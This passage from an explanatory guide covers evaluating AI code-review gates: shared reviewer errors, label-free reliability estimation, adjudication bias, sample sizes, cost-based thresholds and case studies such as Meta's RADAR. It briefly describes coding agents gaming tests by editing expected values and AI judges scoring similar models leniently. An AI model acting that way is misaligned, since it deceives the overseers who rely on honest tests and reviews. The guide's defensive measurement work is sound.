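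The majority vote barely changes, so a team can't tell from the vote's error rate whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. The team has to compare the reviewers' verdicts on the same incorrect software changes.

### How often reviewers share mistakes

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, all the models reviewed the same 55 wrong patches. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort missed 26 and Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort missed 28. If their errors were independent, they would share about 13 misses (26 × 28 ÷ 55), but they shared 21. Rejecting a patch when either model objected would let through 38% of the wrong patches, compared with 47% for Opus alone and 24% if their errors were independent.

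What the reviewers caught varied far more with the patch than with the model and effort setting. Some patches were hard for every setting. But labeling errors may account for part of this, because when an overly strict test rejects a patch that two models sensibly accept, the models appear to share a mistake. Evaluators should check the labels of cases that more than one reviewer missed before concluding that the reviewers share a weakness.

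Both of these models come from Anthropic, so a reviewer from another company might add more, but two studies suggest that the benefit may be limited. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

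This measure doesn't transfer directly to a gate, because two reviewers who are both wrong about a change always give the same verdict. The question for a gate is how often they are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that reduces to a simple formula when there are only two possible answers and the models' probabilities aren't available:

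error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

Error consistency compares two reviewers' observed overlap, the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong, with the overlap expected from two independent reviewers with the same accuracies. On the 55 wrong patches, Opus and Haiku were both right on 22 and both wrong on 21, an overlap of 78%. Independent errors would give 50%, so their error consistency is (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.56. A high score is a reason to doubt that the second reviewer adds much.

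Goel and colleagues applied the full measure to 130 models, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). After allowing for accuracy, the link between similarity and the judge's score was weaker but still present for all nine judges. A reviewer that resembles the model that wrote a change may therefore judge the change too leniently.

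The models in these two studies are all old now, and choosing among fixed answers is very different from reviewing code with tools. But some evidence from programming supports the same conclusion. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a 2025 study of code generation and repair in which models that voted on candidate solutions converged on the same plausible but wrong ones. Selecting for diversity instead of popularity recovered up to 95% of the gain that fully independent models would have achieved.

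People also make the same mistakes as one another. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most versions give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

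Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined so far all appeared in programs from different universities. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle at the chosen point could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180.

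Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second explanation is particularly relevant when reviewers check changes that have already passed a test suite, because the wrong changes that remain may well be the ones most likely to fool every reviewer.

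The experiment used short programs for a single task, and Knight and Leveson didn't conclude that N-version programming is useless. Supporters of the method objected to the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts later work by Hatton showing that several versions can still improve reliability without being independent. Similarly, a second reviewer can help, but the benefit can't be calculated by multiplying the reviewers' error rates.

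*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses separate measures for how differently programs are written and whether they fail on the same inputs. Two AI reviews can likewise differ in their wording, or in the commands the models ran, and still miss the same fault.

### Estimating reliability without labels

A majority vote treats all reviewers as equally reliable. Dawid–Skene estimation, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, gives more weight to the better ones, and it can do so without knowing the right answers. It works in rounds:

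1. Give each change a provisional label, usually the majority verdict.
2. Compare each reviewer with these labels to estimate that reviewer's false acceptance and false alarm rates, and the overall share of wrong changes.
3. Use the estimates to calculate the probability that each change is wrong.
4. Estimate the rates again from these probabilities, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

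The third step can overturn a majority. Suppose 15% of changes are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 90% of wrong changes and 2% of correct ones, while B and C each accept 40% of wrong changes and 80% of correct ones. A rejects a change that B and C accept. Before the reviews, the odds that the change is wrong are 15 to 85, or about 0.18. A's rejection multiplies them by 45 (0.9 ÷ 0.02), and each acceptance multiplies them by 0.5 (0.4 ÷ 0.8). The final odds are about 2 to 1, so the change is probably wrong even though most of the reviewers accepted it.

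This calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, and shared mistakes can make its estimates badly wrong. In the extreme case, B and C are the same model under two names and always give the same verdict. They win every majority vote, so their verdicts become the provisional labels and their estimated error rates are zero. Whenever A rejects a change they accept, the method counts it as A's mistake. If all three accept a wrong change, nothing in the data reveals the error. The evaluator therefore needs to check the estimates against some carefully labelled changes, which must include some on which the reviewers were unanimous.

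Even without such extremes, the gain can be small. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) had three AI models classify the purpose of commits, such as fixing a defect or adapting the software to new needs, and compared the results with 618 human labels. Combining the models' labels with Dawid–Skene estimation gave a kappa of 0.72 with the human labels, compared with 0.71 for the best single model. Agreement among the models was 0.84, higher than any model's agreement with the human labels, which suggests that the models made many of the same errors.

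### Settling a dispute

When reviewers disagree about a fact, running the code is usually the quickest way to settle it. The reviewer who objects names an input, the result they expect the patched code to give, and the result it should give, citing the passage in the specification that requires that result. Someone then runs the patched code on that input. For example, if a reviewer objects that the discount function will charge 100 for 100 units at a price of 1, a single run shows whether it does.

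Running the code shows what it does, but not what it should do. Of the 27 false alarms in Shen and colleagues' experiment, one claimed a defect that doesn't occur, two couldn't be confirmed or refuted from the available material, and 24 described real behaviour. In those 24 cases, running the code would have supported the reviewer's facts but left open whether the issue required different behaviour, or whether the official fix had the same defect. Only someone who can interpret or change the specification can settle that.

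Adjudication means resolving a disagreement between reviewers, either through discussion or by giving the decision to someone else. In a discussion, the most senior or most stubborn person may win. A separate adjudicator may side with whichever reviewer has the better reputation. When two AI models disagreed on how to classify a finding, Shen and colleagues gave both answers to a separate run of one of the models and had it decide. The answers were in random order, without the names of the models that had produced them. People can follow the same procedure.

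The evaluator should record each reviewer's verdict before adjudication and calculate agreement from those verdicts. Otherwise, readers can't tell from the final consensus how hard the decisions were. For instance, Shen and colleagues' two models agreed at a kappa of only 0.20 on whether a false alarm was based on a requirement beyond the purpose of the change. Every case still received a label, but the low agreement shows readers that the labels for this question are weak.

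Adjudicating only the disputes between a verifier and its reference labels also biases the results. Suppose a verifier matches the labels on 80 of 100 changes. An adjudicator looks at the other 20 and decides that eight labels were wrong, so the score rises to 88%. The score could not have fallen, because nobody checked the 80 matches for errors. Medical researchers call this problem discrepant analysis. To avoid it, the adjudicator has to examine a random sample of the matches as well, without knowing which cases are disputed.

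### Sending split votes to a person

A gate can also use disagreement as a reason for escalation, accepting or rejecting a change when its reviewers are unanimous and passing it to a person when they split. Rahman and colleagues' results show how well split votes can pick out hard cases, although their models were judging the purpose of commits and not whether the code was correct:

| Models' verdicts | Commits | Majority label matches the human label |
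|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 521 | 86.0% |
| Two agree | 94 | 54.3% |
| All three differ | 3 | No majority |

When two models agreed and the third did not, the majority matched the human label only slightly more than half the time. The third model matched it in 36.2% of these cases, and no model did in the rest. Sending every split to a person would mean checking 97 commits, about one in six.

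A person who checked only the two-to-one splits would have missed most of the commits where the majority label differed from the human one, because the unanimous group is much larger. The labels differed for 43 of the 94 splits and 73 of the 521 unanimous commits. Some of those 73 may be errors in the human labels, since two people who labelled 100 of the commits agreed at a kappa of only 0.68.

The three imaginary reviewers show how shared mistakes affect this kind of gate. Their error rates are the same as before, and 150 of 1,000 changes are again wrong:

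| | Independent errors | 30% of wrong changes fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Changes sent to a person | 337 | 268 |
| Share of these that are wrong | 32% | 14% |
| Wrong changes accepted unanimously | 10 | 45 |
| Share of unanimous acceptances that are wrong | 1.5% | 6.8% |

If reviewers' errors are independent, a split vote is a good warning, because the changes it sends to a person are about twice as likely to be wrong as the average change. With the shared mistakes, those changes are no more likely to be wrong than average. The person would still check more than a quarter of all changes, but most of the faults that get through would have had three approvals.

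A team can check whether its reviewers' errors are independent by having someone carefully review a random sample of the changes that every reviewer accepted. In a sample of 100, that person should find one or two wrong changes if the errors are independent and about seven if they are not. The sample has to be random because someone who picks suspicious-looking changes will tend to miss the well-disguised faults that fooled the reviewers.

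## Designing one evaluation for a merge or release gate

Checking a random sample of accepted changes is also a good way to start testing a complete gate. A gate usually combines tests, AI reviewers and approval rules, and it can fail even when each part works well on its own. At Cloudflare, for example, up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine a merge request. A coordinating agent then removes duplicate findings and judges how serious the rest are, and the system can approve the code or block the merge. If the coordinator dismisses a correct finding, the gate may accept a problem that a reviewer caught.

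The shop with the discount function could test its gate on ordinary changes to measure how often it is wrong in daily use, and on matched pairs to find out which problems it can't handle.

### Ordinary changes

The team takes its 1,000 most recent changes, including those that people rejected, and runs the gate on each one with the project restored to its state at the time. The gate records its verdicts but blocks nothing. The team shouldn't drop changes that look confusing. The FDA warned in its 2007 guidance on medical tests that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use.

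Few teams have time to label 1,000 changes carefully, but they can estimate the false acceptance rate from a sample. Suppose the gate accepts 825 changes and rejects 175. People could label a random fifth of the accepted changes (165) and two-fifths of the rejected ones (70) without seeing the verdicts. If they find 12 wrong changes among the accepted and 36 among the rejected, the team multiplies 12 by 5 and 36 by 2.5 to estimate that the gate accepted 60 wrong changes and rejected 90. The estimated false acceptance rate is 60 ÷ 150, or 40%.

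Without the multiplication, the rate would seem to be 12 ÷ 48, or 25%, because people checked a larger share of the rejected changes. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a review of laboratory methods, calls this error verification bias. Labelling only 235 changes also makes the estimate less precise. The true rate could plausibly be 15 percentage points higher or lower, compared with 8 if people had labelled all 1,000.

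### Four sets of matched pairs

A thousand ordinary changes may include only a few weakened tests or faulty issues, so the team also builds pairs for each of the four problems. The two cases in a pair are as similar as possible, but one fact differs and should change the gate's decision:

| Problem | First case | Right outcome | Second case | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The issue and the contracts both say "100 units or more", and the code uses `>=` | Accept | The same code and contracts, but the issue says "over 100 units" | Query the issue |
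| Test edit | The shop has raised the threshold to 200, and the agent changes the expected total for 100 units from 90 to 100 | Accept | The threshold is still 100, and the agent makes the same edit | Reject |
| Change after approval | Someone corrects a typo on the help page | Keep the approval | Someone raises `DISCOUNT_FROM` to 1,000 | Request a new approval |
| Disagreement | The contracts say where the discount starts | Decide | The contracts don't say, and competent people disagree | Escalate |

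To find contested cases, the team can have three people judge changes independently and keep the ones they still disagree about after discussion. The team can then make a clear version of each contested case to pair with it by adding a sentence that settles the disagreement.

For every case, the team records the verdict, the stated reason and the cost. It also needs one or two extra facts for each problem:

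- Specification: whether the query names the planted fault.
- Test edit: whether the gate reported test gaming or rejected the change for another reason.
- Change after approval: which of the two staleness errors occurred, if any.
- Disagreement: how often the gate escalated each kind of case, and whether it decided the clear ones correctly.

A gate that gives both cases in every pair the same outcome can still get half of the cases right. The team should therefore count the pairs in which both outcomes are right, and sort the failed pairs by whether the gate passed both cases, stopped both, or reversed the correct outcomes.

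An average over the four problems can hide a serious weakness. These two imaginary gates have the same one:

| Pairs with both outcomes right | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 70% | 95% |
| Test edit | 70% | 95% |
| Change after approval | 70% | 2% |
| Disagreement | 70% | 88% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

Gate B mishandles nearly every change made after approval, but a team could probably fix that by tying approvals to the whole commit. Gate B would then be much better than Gate A, which has no such obvious fix. Similarly, the FDA discourages reporting overall agreement alone because it can be high even when a test does very badly on one of the two groups.

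The team also shouldn't average results from the pairs with results from the ordinary changes. The team made half of the paired cases faulty, so the proportion of faults among them isn't evidence of how common such faults are.

### How many changes are enough

For a false acceptance rate, only wrong changes count towards the sample size. If *p* is the expected rate and *d* the acceptable margin of error, the usual formula is:

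*n* = 1.96<sup>2</sup> × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*<sup>2</sup>

For a rate of 10% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138 wrong changes.

Catching about 300 wrong changes without a miss is good evidence that a gate's miss rate is below 1%. A gate that misses 1% of wrong changes has a 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> chance of catching *n* in a row, and this chance falls below 5% at *n* = 299.

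| Aim | Wrong changes needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a rate of about 10% to within 5 points | 138 |
| Estimate a rate of about 10% to within 3 points | 384 |
| Estimate a rate of about 40% to within 5 points | 369 |
| Show that the rate is below 1%, with no misses | 299 |
| Show that the rate is below 1%, with one miss | 473 |

If 15% of ordinary changes are wrong, the team has to label about 920 of them to find 138 wrong ones, and about 2,000 to find 299. Pairs require less labeling because the team already knows which case is faulty. With 140 pairs for each of the four problems, or 560 pairs and 1,120 cases in total, the team can estimate each miss rate to within 5 percentage points if the rates are around 10%. One run costs about $106 at 9 or 10 cents a review, but $16,800–28,000 at $15–25 a review. Building and checking the pairs will probably take far more of people's time than running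 them.

A team that releases once a week has only 52 releases a year, so it would have to assemble extra releases from past changes to test a release gate.

To compare two gates, the team should run both on the same changes, because this requires a smaller sample. Suppose one gate accepts 20% of wrong changes and the other accepts 10%, including 5% that both accept. Testing both gates on the same set of about 155 wrong changes gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With separate samples, each gate would need about 199. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates such sample sizes and can account for changes that are hard for both gates.

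These formulas are for planning. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the standard margins of error become unreliable with fewer than a few hundred cases. Other formulas, such as Wilson's method, work better with small samples. For 14 misses in 138 cases, Wilson's method gives a range of 6% to 16%.

### Why changes from one repository overlap

These sample sizes assume that each change is an independent observation. Changes from the same repository share code, conventions and often authors, so a gate that misses one fault there may miss others for the same reason. If *m* changes come from each repository and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the effective sample size is the total number of changes divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

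*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a median *ρ* of 0.034 across 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified. Even with a correlation this weak, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. These systems were solving tasks, not reviewing changes, so a team would need to measure the correlation for its own gate.

Adding more changes from the same few repositories eventually stops helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of repositories divided by *ρ*. With four repositories and *ρ* at 0.034, the limit is about 118, so no number of changes would reach an effective sample size of 138. With 12 repositories, about 219 changes would be enough.

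That limit applies when the team wants to know how the gate will perform on other repositories. If a company has only four repositories, it can sample changes from all of them in proportion to how many each receives. Differences between the repositories will then add little uncertainty to the result for those four.

Results on planted faults can be much more closely correlated. On a set of maths problems made from templates, Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 between results on problems from the same template. Scores on 100 problems typically varied by 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates and by 2.7 points when they came from 100. A team that makes 140 faulty changes by turning `>=` into `>` in 140 places may get similarly correlated results, so it needs many kinds of fault. Repeated runs aren't independent either. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), which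 compared the costs of coding agents, 712 runs per setup gave only as much information as about 38 to 45 separate tasks.

Overlap between tasks matters more in some benchmarks than in others. *OpenGameEval* (2026) tested agents on game programming and found practically no correlation between tasks that shared files. But *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that accounting for shared repositories changed which models were in the leading group on some versions of SWE-bench.

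*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) corrects the margin of error for results that come from the same group, such as a repository. For every two results in a group, the correction multiplies their differences from the average score. It then divides the sum of these products by *n*<sup>2</sup>, where *n* is the total number of results, and adds this to the square of the ordinary standard error. If the gate tends to fail on the same repositories, the products are mostly positive and the margin grows. But corrections that rely on the sample alone need a reasonable number of repositories. When Qiu used a related method with only two, its "95%" ranges contained the true score 53% of the time.

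### Decisions to make before the first run

Before running the gate, the team should write down its exact version, the list of cases, the main measures and how serious each kind of error is. Otherwise someone can search the results for a measure on which their favourite gate does well. The team should also specify how to treat escalations and unusable verdicts. For medical tests with unclear results, the FDA suggests calculating the rates twice, counting the unclear results once as positive and once as negative. Doing the same with a gate's escalations would show how much its score depends on them.

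Departures from the plan are common, and the team should report them. Shen and colleagues list 19, including the error that made them drop three patches needlessly. They later gave those patches to all three models at every effort setting, and all 27 reviews accepted the patch, although two of the three patches were wrong. The error had removed some of the hardest cases from the sample, which is a good reason to account for every excluded case.

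The people who label the changes shouldn't know who wrote them or what the gate decided. If the gate normally uses the author's record, it should also see the author's name in the evaluation, because it may decide differently without it. The team can run each case with and without the name and count how many verdicts change.

The cases should come from private code or from changes made after the model's training data ends. This applies to planted faults too, because a model that remembers the original version of a public file may notice the difference without understanding the fault. Yang and colleagues found that private code may also be harder to review, so a lower score on it doesn't prove that the model had memorised the public code.

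### Rechecking a sample of all the labels

An example in the FDA's guidance shows how much discrepant analysis, which rechecks only the disputed labels, can inflate a test's apparent accuracy. A new medical test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. An accurate third test, run only on the nine disagreements, matches the new test on eight, which raises the apparent agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%.

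The new test missed seven of the 51 people with the condition, but by the revised labels it missed only one of 46, because nobody rechecked the six people whom both original tests had missed. The same mistake in evaluating a merge gate would make a false acceptance rate of 14% look like 2%.

The FDA notes that even settling the disagreements with a coin toss would raise the apparent agreement. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that the bias usually favours the test and that its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on how common the condition is. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, objects to the method on principle, because a test under evaluation shouldn't help determine the truth it is scored against.

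In the shop's sample of 235 ordinary changes, the gate's verdict differs from the label on 46 and matches it on 189. A second person could recheck the labels on all 46 and on a random third of the matches (63), without knowing which changes are matches. Each label error found among the 63 then counts three times, in addition to the earlier weights, because each rechecked match represents three. Rechecking every label, as Shen and colleagues did with their 90, is simpler when the sample is small.

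### Setting the threshold from the costs

A missed fault usually costs more than a needless rejection, so Shen and colleagues recommend that future studies fix a cost weighting and an expected share of wrong changes in advance. Suppose the gate gives each change a probability of being wrong, and a needless rejection costs one hour of a developer's time. For 1,000 changes, 150 of them wrong, three possible thresholds might give these results:

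| Reject above | Missed faults | Needless rejections | Total hours if a missed fault costs 2 | If it costs 4 | If it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 90 | 17 | 197 | 377 | 1,817 |
| 20% | 60 | 85 | 205 | 325 | 1,285 |
| 5% | 30 | 255 | 315 | 375 | 855 |

The threshold that wastes the least time is 33% when a missed fault wastes two hours, 20% when it wastes four, and 5% when it wastes 20. Balanced accuracy is 75% at both the 20% and 5% thresholds, so it wouldn't help the team choose between them.

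The thresholds come from comparing the average cost of accepting a change with that of rejecting it. If *p* is the probability that the change is wrong, accepting it costs *p* × *M* on average, where *M* is the cost of a missed fault. Rejecting it costs (1 − *p*) × *R* on average, where *R* is the cost of a needless rejection. Rejection has the lower average cost when *p* is above *R* ÷ (*R* + *M*). This threshold is 1/3, 1/5 and 1/21 for the three costs in the table.

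The gate can also escalate a change to a person. If the person can settle a case in half an hour and a missed fault wastes four hours, the gate should accept changes with less than a 12.5% chance of being faulty, reject those above 50% and escalate the rest. These thresholds assume that the person is always right. People make mistakes, so the best range for escalation is narrower in practice.

The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose only 15 of every 1,000 changes were wrong and the error rates at each threshold stayed the same. Even if each missed fault lost the team 20 hours, the 33% threshold would lose the least time, about 200 hours compared with 356 for the 5% threshold. The gate's probabilities would then be far too high, and the team would have to recalibrate them. The team should also choose the threshold on one set of changes and measure the error rates on another,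 because the threshold that does best on one set may do so partly by luck.

### What happens after release

Many companies use staged rollouts, releasing a version to a small share of users first and to more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose one order in 200 is for exactly 100 units. A first stage of 600 orders has a 95% chance of including at least one such order. But the version with `>` would charge the full price for it without crashing, so the team would find out only if somebody noticed. The number of faults a rollout exposes is therefore only a minimum for the number in the version.

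Reverts, where developers undo a merged change, and production incidents, where a fault disrupts the live service, can also reveal faults that the gate accepted. Rejected changes never reach users, so these records don't show when the gate rejected a good change. They also omit the wrong changes that the gate stopped, so release data can give the share of accepted changes that caused trouble but not the false acceptance rate.

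No published study seems to combine ordinary changes, matched pairs and release data, but Meta has measured a working gate by its reverts and incidents. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, which merges some changes without human review. For most AI-written changes, the gate works as follows:

1. Fixed rules exclude some code, such as open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting rules. Some automated sources also need a clean record over the previous 60 days.
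2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident and compares it with a threshold.
3. An AI reviewer reads the change. It must find no sign of risk and be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe.
4. A change that passes is merged after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. Anything that fails goes to human review.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes.

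RADAR handles changes that already look safe, so these results don't show that it reviews code better than people do. Deleting unused code, for example, would rarely cause an incident whoever reviewed it. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that changes weren't assigned to RADAR at random. Meta could make a fairer comparison by sending human reviewers a random few per cent of the changes that RADAR would otherwise merge. Incidents are rare, so the comparison would need many changes, but RADAR reviews up to 25,000 a day.

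Meta also loosened the risk threshold so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify, up from 25%. Adams and colleagues say this didn't reduce safety. But they give revert and incident rates only for all 535,290 changes together, so readers can't compare the rates before and after the threshold was loosened.

They don't measure needless rejections either. Meta could estimate these from its own records, since human reviewers handle the changes that RADAR rejects. If reviewers merge many of those changes unaltered and nobody later reverts them, the gate is probably too strict.

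Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and had OpenAI's Codex review each one. Engineers who had dealt with the incidents judged that Codex's comments would have made a difference in more than 10 cases, or about 22%, according to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026). If that means 11 of 50, the true share could plausibly lie between 13% and 35%.

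All these changes had already passed Datadog's review, so this is a hard test of whether Codex finds what people miss. But the engineers knew what had gone wrong, which may have made vague comments seem more useful than they would have been at the time. OpenAI also sells Codex, so it has an interest in a good result. Datadog replayed only changes that had contributed to incidents, so the test can't measure how often Codex raises false alarms. Adding a similar, harmless change for each incident would make that possible and turn the replay into another set of matched pairs.

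A gate can also change after the team has tested it, because vendors update their AI reviewers. In CodeReviewBench's daily data, Zhang and colleagues found eight abrupt shifts in the scores of six review tools, and five of those shifts matched updates the vendors had announced. The team should rerun its pairs after each known update, and whenever the gate's acceptance rate jumps for no clear reason.

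People can keep measuring both kinds of error by labelling a few accepted and a few rejected changes, chosen at random. Five of each per week gives 260 of each in a year. If about 7% of accepted changes are wrong, a sample of 260 is enough to estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points.
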